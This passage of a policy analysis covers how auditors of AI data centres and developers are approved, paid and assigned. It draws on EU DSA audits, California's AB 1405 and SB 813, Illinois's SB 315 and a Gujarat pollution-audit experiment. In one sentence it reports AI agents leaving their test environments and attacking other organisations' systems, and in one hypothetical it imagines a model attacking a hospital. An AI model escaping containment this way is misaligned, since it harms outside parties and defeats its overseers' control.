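
A firm that meets all these rules has shown only that it can audit an AI management system. The joint ISO and IEC standard covers only organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems (IEC, 2025). At Stargate Abilene, OpenAI clearly qualifies. Crusoe, which runs the building, might qualify if it used AI to control the cooling, but its certificate would then cover how it manages the cooling software, not the site's PUE, the strength of its locks or the number of operations its chips performed last month.

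ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, has supplements for energy management (ISO 50003) and information security (ISO/IEC 27006). Even if a regime for whole data centres required accreditation under all three, the audit team would still lack an accredited method for measuring computing power.

### Large platforms choose their own auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides the best recent evidence on how auditing works when no one approves the auditors. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year.

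*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists the legal conditions for an auditor: it must have proven expertise, must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, must not audit the platform for more than ten years in a row and must not take a fee that depends on the result. But no public body checks whether a firm meets these conditions before it starts work.

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, published in late 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X hired FTI Consulting instead, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist firm.

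#### The opinions

Article 37, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows three opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. Most overall opinions were negative, even though the platforms choose and pay their auditors. Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), all of KPMG, counted 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first year. For the second year, KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted 19 out of 23. Of the other four, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, Stripchat received a fully positive one, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

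These totals make the platforms look worse than the detailed results do. Auditors also gave an opinion on each duty, and only 11% of those were negative in the first year and 6% in the second. Evidently a few failures are enough to make the overall opinion negative. The count is also uncertain, because KPMG later put the first-year share at 84%, or 16 of the 19 reports rather than 18. The earlier count included qualified opinions, which may explain the difference.

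#### How comparable they were

The Commission's detailed audit rules are intended partly to make audits comparable across the industry, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels, but largely let auditors choose their methods and benchmarks. Zornetta notes that large audit firms themselves warned during the consultation that this would make the results harder to compare.

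Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had mostly copied its audit criteria for Facebook from the law. Where the law was vague, EY added Facebook's own definition. For one rule on handling complaints, Facebook defined "timely" as 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, barred EY from interpreting the law. A platform that defined "timely" as two weeks could therefore have passed the same test more easily. The equivalent in a PUE audit would be letting the operator decide whether its chillers count towards the facility's energy use.

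Auditors can also reach similar opinions by doing different work. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audits of eight platforms on one rule about disclosing influencers' advertising. The auditors found all eight platforms compliant, though they seemed to understand the rule differently and tested compliance with different degrees of rigour. Zornetta adds that the reports covered different periods, and that the audits of X and Wikipedia did not use the international assurance standard that the others followed.

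Auditors differed most clearly in how they treated platforms under investigation by the Commission. In the second year, X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single duty, but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would conclude that X had failed and would learn nothing about Facebook or Instagram.

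Wikipedia's results also changed sharply, although by Albert's account it kept the same auditor. In the first year the auditor found it compliant with all 77 duties that applied, the only clean result among the 19. In the second year it had the highest share of negative opinions of any platform. Wikipedia may have become less compliant, or the auditor may have become stricter. KPMG also had to convert broader opinions on Wikipedia into opinions on individual duties, which could have exaggerated the change.

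#### How X changed auditors

Many auditors gave no opinion on duties the Commission was investigating. EY left 14 provisions out of its Facebook audit for this reason. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 explicitly allows such gaps, and that auditors should look especially hard where a regulator already suspects a problem.

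FTI, X's first-year auditor, gave opinions on duties under investigation and was the only first-year auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform handles risks to society. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the second year. BDO belonged to the industry group and withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. Albert suspects that X chose BDO for that reason. X could switch because the law lets platforms replace their auditors without anyone's approval.

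Some of FTI's auditing was questionable. Zornetta cites FTI's finding that X gave researchers proper access to public data, a finding that contradicted the Commission's preliminary charges. Because no approver examines both firms' working papers, outsiders can't tell which of FTI's judgements were sound.

An approver would have solved only part of this. It could have compared how different firms tested the same rule, and suspended a firm that accepted its client's definitions too easily. It would still have needed common criteria, which are the scheme owner's job. Stopping a platform from replacing a critical auditor would have required a separate rule on who chooses the auditor. There was no comparable group of platforms with approved auditors, so we can't tell from the DSA how much difference approval would have made.

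The UK's Online Safety Act gives the regulator more control. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a report by a "skilled person" whom it appoints or approves for that particular job. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that these reports help Ofcom investigate possible breaches or understand a service's risks. Approving auditors job by job gives a regulator a say over each one without requiring a permanent approval system, but it would be slow if hundreds of sites needed an audit every year.

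The DSA model is spreading to AI companies. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, and the stricter duties apply from January 2027. OpenAI will have to hire an auditor for ChatGPT, but that audit won't cover the data centres that run it. The rules could still change, because the Commission is evaluating the DSA and aims to finish by November 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports.

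### Which audits a public body should do itself

To approve auditors is to assume that private firms should do the audits. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) question that assumption for advanced AI. They compared nine audit regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and radio equipment.

They found that public bodies did more of the work when the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were poorly understood and failure could badly harm outsiders. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in writing the tests, gathering the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

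They therefore conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. A private auditor that depends on its client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and its mistakes could harm people who had no say in hiring it. They would still leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight, except security audits that involve sensitive information.

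A test of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model from Abilene would fall under that exception. The auditors would learn where the defences are weakest, and their report would be useful to attackers.

The main objection is that governments don't have the staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for AI audits, and up to a dozen auditors to gather evidence about a single threat. They reached these rough figures by scaling other regulators' staff numbers to the size of the US generative-AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. The result depends heavily on which industry is used for comparison. Scaling from aviation's 1,800 audit staff gives 600 to 900, while scaling from nuclear cybersecurity's 40 gives 1,250 to 2,000.

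For data centres, the number of sites is a more useful starting point. Suppose a country has 40 large AI sites, and inspectors visit each one twice a year. If each visit takes six people four weeks, including preparation and the report, the total is 1,920 person-weeks a year. At 44 working weeks per inspector, the country needs about 44 inspectors. A large country could manage that, although people with the right skills could probably earn more at the companies they would be inspecting. If the same inspectors also had to check the water meters at 2,000 ordinary data centres, they would have little time left for the AI sites.

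Stein and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public body keeps a pool of accredited outside experts and appoints them when it needs more people. Those with deep access to models would need security clearance. The division of work between public and private auditors can also change over time. In aviation and several other fields, public bodies first learned from their access to companies' information, then wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually passed work to private auditors. For compute-use audits, a public body still has to learn what a good audit looks like.

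The evidence for all this is fairly weak, because the study describes who does the work in each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits succeed. Heavy public involvement in aviation might be the reason flying is safe, or a result of public concern about crashes. The argument from sensitive information is stronger. With public inspectors, fewer people outside government would learn how to break into the site, even if those inspectors were no better at auditing.

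Private firms can therefore do resource audits and routine security certification, and can check billing records and declared totals of computing power at cooperative sites. A public body should do the audit itself, or appoint cleared experts, when it tests defences against foreign states or suspects that an operator is hiding a training run. The table shows how well each way of approving private auditors suits the three kinds of audit.

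| Design | Resource audits | Security audits | Compute-use audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body | Best choice: methods are settled and there are many sites | Good for routine certification; too little for defences against states | Too early: no agreed test of an auditor's competence |
| Statutory oversight board | Worth the cost if results lead to large penalties or payments | Useful where many private firms audit critical sites | Useful later, once private firms do these audits regularly |
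| Scheme owner | Acceptable for a voluntary label | Risky if the owner's income depends on sites passing | Good for trials of new methods; a weak basis for penalties |
| State register or licence | Useful as a list of accredited firms; weak alone | Useful if the licence includes background checks | Useful for cleared experts who support public inspectors |
| No approval | Only for private deals whose parties can judge the auditor | Unsuitable for critical sites | Unsuitable |

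## How California and Illinois regulate auditors of AI developers

California and Illinois have passed laws on outside audits of companies that develop AI models, but the laws don't cover audits of data centres. At Stargate Abilene, they could apply to how OpenAI manages its models, but not to Crusoe's use of electricity and water. They are still useful to anyone designing an audit regime for data centres, because California has written detailed rules for approving and removing auditors in a new field, and Illinois has made audits compulsory.

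California regulates AI auditors in two tiers. Under AB 1405, firms that sell a certain kind of AI audit will have to join a state register. Under SB 813, an auditor can also apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO), which involves a test of competence and independence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026, and the state's Government Operations Agency will run both tiers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the laws, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, which may have made the laws easier to support.

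### Which audits fall under AB 1405

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as an audit of the controls, processes or systems around an AI model that are necessary for compliance with state law. An audit of a site's PUE for a future tenant falls outside this definition, as would most audits of a building's locks.

An audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework would probably count as a covered AI audit under AB 1405. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. If OpenAI's framework promised that only named employees could copy its most advanced model, an auditor testing that promise might need to examine access controls on Oracle's servers in Abilene. A covered audit can therefore involve visiting a data centre, but AB 1405 gives the auditor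 no right of entry, so Oracle and Crusoe would have to agree to the visit.

### What registration requires

To register, an auditor gives the agency its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also supplies a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

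Nothing in the law requires the agency to test an applicant's competence. A firm with no accreditation could register by listing none. But once registered, it must assign people who together have the skills the audit needs, and it must follow these rules on independence:

- It may not audit a company if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a relationship.
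- It may not evaluate systems or controls that it designed, built or ran for the auditee.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while the audit is under way.

An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors, for 12 months after an audit, from taking a job with the company they had audited. The enacted version lets them apply for one within days of finishing the audit. Auditors who hope for such a job have a reason to soften their final report, so a data-centre regime should restore the 12-month ban.

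The rules are also looser in places than the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). AB 1405 does not limit consecutive audits or specifically ban auditors that recently sold the auditee other services. Its general ban on conflicts of interest might rule out a firm with a large consulting contract, but the firm itself first decides whether it has a conflict.

### What the report must contain and who receives it

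The auditor's report must state the audit's scope, its results, the evidence for them and, where appropriate, possible remedies for each deficiency. It must also state whether the auditee has followed its internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the audit's scope. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with the law.

The most useful requirement is that the report must list anything within the scope that the auditor left out, and any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. If OpenAI let an auditor read its security policy but Oracle refused access to the servers, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. Otherwise, a reader might assume that the auditor had also tested the security controls.

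The law does not require an overall opinion or a stated level of assurance. One auditor could spend two days on interviews and another two months on tests, and both reports could contain all the required parts. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Where there are none, the auditor and its client have much more freedom to choose the criteria, which was also a weakness of the DSA audits.

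The auditor must give this report to the auditee but need not give it to the agency or the public. A developer could therefore receive a damning report and not disclose it. However, the auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could examine them later.

### Complaints, removal and referral

Any individual will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

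Removal from the register will be a serious sanction from 1 January 2029, when selling covered AI audits without registration becomes illegal. But AB 1405 contains no fines, so the Attorney General would need to find any penalty in another law. Its referral clause mentions only registered auditors and does not specify what happens to someone who sells audits without ever registering.

The bigger weakness is that investigations start with a complaint. A developer has little reason to complain about a lenient auditor, and outsiders will often have no report to complain about. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to know about misconduct. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not stop its employees from reporting its violations to the authorities or punish them for doing so. This protection covers information about the auditor's misconduct, so an employee who wants to reveal that the developer's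 systems are dangerous would need protection from another law.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms count as meeting the rules on independence, competence and report contents if they follow their own professional standards and their report covers the required subjects. If the agency decides that an accountant or firm has violated the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. This exception could cover much of the market if large accounting firms dominate it as they did the first DSA audits. The exception avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, but it leaves a board that specialises in accounting to judge whether an AI audit was competent.

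### Designation as an IVO

Unlike registration, SB 813 requires the agency to assess applicants. An applicant must show its qualifications, describe its proposed benchmarks and methods, and supply documents that let the agency check its claims. The enacted text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

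The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must take into account failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence, and cybersecurity lapses. Cybersecurity would matter especially for data centres, because an attacker could steal the list of a site's weaknesses from its auditor.

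This resembles accreditation, with a state agency in place of an accreditation body. But SB 813 does not require the agency to watch an IVO carry out an audit, repeat its tests or reassess it at fixed intervals. The agency could add these checks to its procedures. If it doesn't, an IVO might win approval with a good application and then do poor audits for years.

An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods, changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and changes to its application. It does not have to include what the IVO found at any company. The IVO can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from the report if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can.

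California has settled who will approve IVOs but not what they must test against. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has no such commission. It instead requires the agency to convene working groups to help identify standards, and their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If IVOs are approved before standards are set, two of them could test the same model in different ways and produce results that can't be compared.

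### What an audit is worth in court

A developer's main legal reason to pay for a voluntary audit is a clause in SB 813 that applies when someone sues over harm caused by an AI system. Under this clause, an audit done under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant to the case but does not decide it. According to Mondaq's legal summary, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

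Developers can't yet count on much protection from the clause, which applies only to audits that follow a standard identified under SB 813. An audit against a standard that the agency never adopts may not qualify. An audit could also hurt the developer. For example, an auditor might warn that a model could reach the open internet from its test environment, and the developer might do nothing. If the model then attacked a hospital's computers and the hospital's lawyers obtained the report, it would help them show that the developer knew about the danger.

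A similar clause for data centres would have less effect. Lawsuits over harm are a poor way to enforce a PUE limit, because nobody can trace an injury to a PUE of 1.25 instead of 1.20. The clause might work better for security, where a tenant could sue after a theft.

### Deadlines under Executive Order N-9-26

SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its rules for IVOs, and AB 1405 gives it until 1 January 2029 to open the register. On 18 September 2026, Newsom told the agency to move faster in Executive Order N-9-26. The order followed several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

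| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline reported under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027, though one summary also gives 1 May |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered firms | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Mondaq gives conflicting dates for the register, with 1 May 2027 in its main text and 1 December 2027 in its list of deadlines. The December date is more likely to be right, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* also gives it and links the May date only to IVOs. An auditor whose plans depend on the date should check the order itself.

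If the register opens in December 2027, firms will still be able to sell audits without registering for the next 13 months. The agency could use that time to find out how many auditors there are and which standards they use. A later governor could withdraw the order, but the deadlines in the statutes would still apply.

Neither statute sets a date for designating the first IVO, so the agency could publish its criteria on time and still have no approved organisations for months.

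### The November 2026 proposals

The order also called for recommendations on stricter laws. The agency published them in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the report as a plan for mandatory standards and oversight. However, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that none of the recommendations is binding unless the legislature passes a law.

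Under the proposals, the state would set minimum standards for AI companies. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn these into test procedures and assess large developers throughout the training, development and use of their models. IVOs would have enough access to the models to do this and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical expertise. It might also assign auditors to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

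| | Register (AB 1405) | IVO designation (SB 813) | November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers undergo an audit? | No | No | Yes, large developers |
| What does the state test? | Nothing in advance | Competence, methods and independence | Independence and technical expertise, as conditions of a licence |
| What does the state receive? | Registration details and complaints | Yearly reports on methods, governance and funding | Unredacted findings about developers |
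| How does an auditor lose its status? | Removal after a violation | Suspension or termination | Loss of its licence |
| Can the state act against a dangerous model? | Not under this law | Not under this law | Yes, by ordering a halt |

The duty to send findings to the state would be the biggest improvement. A regulator could compare reports by different IVOs and notice, for example, that one had never found a serious fault. It could also act on a bad result without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. The regulator would need secure systems to store the reports and staff who can understand them.

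State officials could issue an emergency order to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate what had happened.

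Large developers would have to show in advance that they could shut down their models. An auditor who watched a developer switch off a model at one data centre, such as one in Abilene, wouldn't know whether the same command worked everywhere, because models like OpenAI's may run at many sites owned by other companies. The auditor would first need a complete list of the sites, which a register of data centres could help to check.

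The report also proposes that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This is the closest proposal to the compute-use audits that a data-centre regime might include. The disclosures would be hard to verify, because billing and chip records can show the most computing power a developer could have used in total, but not reliably whether an AI system was designing its successor or writing ordinary software. An auditor would need the developer's own records of what each computing job did.

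Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them. CalMatters reports that he supported one of the ideas in the report, public funding for a state computing service, but that is little evidence of his view on licensed auditors or emergency shutdowns.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires AI companies to adopt safety frameworks and to have a third party report every year on whether they comply, as Ya Libnan explains. Under the law, developers can't avoid a bad audit by declining to be audited, as they can in California.

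However, the Illinois audit checks a company against its own promises. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for 30 days before release but tests for only 25, while another promises five days and does five. The first would fail the audit and the second would pass, even though the first tested for five times as long. Unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the framework, it encourages developers to promise less. A data-centre law that only required operators to meet their own water targets would likewise encourage them to set weak targets.

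If a statute requires an audit and defines the auditor's competence and independence but names no body to assess them, the developer will in practice decide whether its auditor qualifies. Large platforms were in this position under the DSA. Anyone who wants to copy SB 315 would therefore need to check how it defines an auditor and who, if anyone, can reject the company's choice. Illinois could solve the problem by accepting only auditors that another body has approved, which could include California's IVOs once they exist.

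A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports the bill, and OpenAI supports a narrower version. These evaluations would reveal dangers that a developer's framework omits, but they require deeper access and more specialised staff than a review of documents.

### The cost of different rules in each state

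The Business Software Alliance (2025), the software industry's main lobby group, opposed an earlier version of the register bill, AB 1405, in August 2025. A common worry about such state laws is that companies will face different standards in every state. Ya Libnan, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports more than 600 AI bills in 47 states.

The burden on developers could be considerable. A developer subject to the Illinois law and the Massachusetts bill would need one report and three evaluations a year. A voluntary audit in California would bring the total to five examinations, possibly by five firms asking different questions. The developer's security staff would have to explain the same controls each time, and every extra auditor with access to a model is another possible source of leaks.

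To limit this, SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards as far as practicable, and to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements if they also satisfy SB 813. Mondaq points out that existing audits would not automatically count as equivalent. Someone would still have to compare an existing report, such as a SOC 2 report, with California's requirements and fill any gaps.

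Supporters reply that the alternative is to trust the companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That is a good argument for outside audits, but not for five different ones. States could agree on a common set of tests and let each regulator decide what to do about the results. Data-centre rules would be easier to share because Illinois and California measure electricity in the same unit, the kilowatt-hour.

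### What a data-centre law could borrow

A state that wants annual audits of energy, water and security at its large AI sites could adopt several of California's clauses almost unchanged. These include the grounds for suspending an IVO, the ten-year rule on records, and the protection for employees who report their own firm. The duty to disclose gaps in access would be especially valuable at shared sites. If another company owned the chillers and refused to show its meter, the auditor would have to disclose that it had not checked the chillers' energy use when reviewing the PUE figure.

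The state would have to write other parts itself, because AB 1405 and SB 813 do not require operators to undergo an audit, allow auditors to enter a building, or limit energy or water use. The new law would need to bind the operator, the tenant and the AI developer separately, since each holds different evidence. It should also give the regulator the full report and the power to order changes.

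## Paying and assigning auditors

The operator of a data centre usually chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to renew the contract. Suppose an auditor charges $250,000 a year to check a site's energy use and expects to keep the work for five years. If its first report gives the site less than a top grade for power usage effectiveness (PUE), the operator may hire another firm, and the auditor would lose $1 million in fees over the remaining four years. A lenient report loses the auditor no money unless someone finds out, and it may attract other operators who want similar treatment.

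Independence rules often start with a ban on owning shares in the auditee. This stops an auditor from profiting when the auditee's share price rises, but an auditor with no shares still stands to lose the same $1 million. A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result has a similar gap, because the operator can pay in full for an unfavourable report and never hire the auditor again. California's rules for AI auditors don't solve this problem, because they don't treat reasonable payment for an audit as a threat to independence.

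### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to remove this conflict comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Most of these plants hired and paid a private firm, which visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases.

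The scheme's rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

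The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
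- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors' readings for dust in chimney gases were especially suspicious. They had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass without attracting attention.

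Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the old system's audits than in the back-checks. The new system cut this gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants in the new system, so the improvement can't be explained by the more honest firms joining it.

#### What happened to pollution

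About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

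The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator responded over 70% of the time with a closure notice or an order to cut off the plant's electricity. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A data-centre operator whose PUE is slightly too high might likewise ignore an honest audit if it expects no more than a letter.

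Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive", partly because they left out some of the plants' costs of reducing pollution.

#### What the experiment can't separate

Plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and plants would go on looking for lenient auditors without assignment. Assignment alone would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

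Accuracy pay started a year later, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This comparison wasn't randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. The evidence for back-checks alone is weaker still, and comes from auditors who reported more accurately at plants in the old system after a back-check on one of their other clients.

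The three-year limit applied to both groups, so the experiment didn't test the effect of rotation. But it shows that false reporting can be widespread despite compulsory rotation.

#### What may not carry over to data centres

In the first year, Gujarat's 42 private audit firms offered to do more audits under the new system than the researchers needed. Auditors of AI are much scarcer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people who work on the most advanced AI. METR, one of the best known, has between 21 and 50 staff. If only three firms could audit how a site uses its computing power, and one was excluded because it had advised the operator, the random draw would be between the other two. The operator could try to win over both by promising them other work.

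Back-checks also need something a second person can measure again. An inspector can reread an electricity meter or test it against another one. A simulated attack on a site's defences might fail one week and succeed the next, even if both teams worked honestly, so it would be unfair to cut the pay of the team that failed.

The experiment was also short, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They add that assignments of more than one year may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

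### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the company that sells a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* explains. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears that AI audits will repeat this mistake.

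Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that support the comparison. Griffin and Tang studied two teams at the same rating agency that both judged complex bundles of debt. The internal monitoring team was more accurate than the business-side team, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond sellers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the seller-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

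In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. This made it harder for bond sellers to withhold payment after a bad rating, but they could still choose a different agency for their next bond. Congress passed further reforms in 2010. In *What’s (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) argues that these reforms have failed and blames regulators for thwarting them.

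The comparison with credit ratings fits audits of model safety better than audits of power usage effectiveness (PUE). A credit rating is a forecast, and it may take years to find out that it was too generous. An opinion on whether a model is safe to release is closer to this kind of forecast. PUE is a measurement, so a back-check can expose a false figure within weeks.

### AI evaluators who depend on access

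AI evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often before release. Many are non-profits that take little or no money from developers for their tests, but they still need the developers' permission to run them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's register of AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

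Refusing fees doesn't remove all financial ties either. The evaluator Transluce has never done a paid evaluation, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, but 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. The donations had no conditions attached, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but a report that badly damaged Anthropic could still make the donors who work there poorer.

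The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter on 18 September 2026 about evaluators who work inside AI companies. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum demands that developers do not own or govern these evaluators, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's more detailed standard for not addressing future access. An evaluator could meet every financial condition and still soften its report so that the developer would invite it back.

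The letter's best proposal for addressing this problem is to have several evaluators at each company. The signatories want each evaluator to have the same access as the company's own safety staff, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A developer could then no longer reward the friendliest evaluator with better access to its models. But if the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can still end an evaluator's access altogether.

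Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

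An auditor with a legal right to enter and check electricity meters needs little goodwill from the operator. But without a legal right to Oracle's and OpenAI's records, an auditor of computing use at Stargate Abilene would depend on those companies' goodwill, much as the AI evaluators do, no matter who paid the auditor.

#### Proposals for pooled funding and state assignment

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. California's November proposals, which include possible state assignment of auditors, would add a surcharge to audit fees. CalMatters reports that the money would go to CalCompute, the planned public computing service. The surcharge would therefore make audits more expensive without making auditors more independent.

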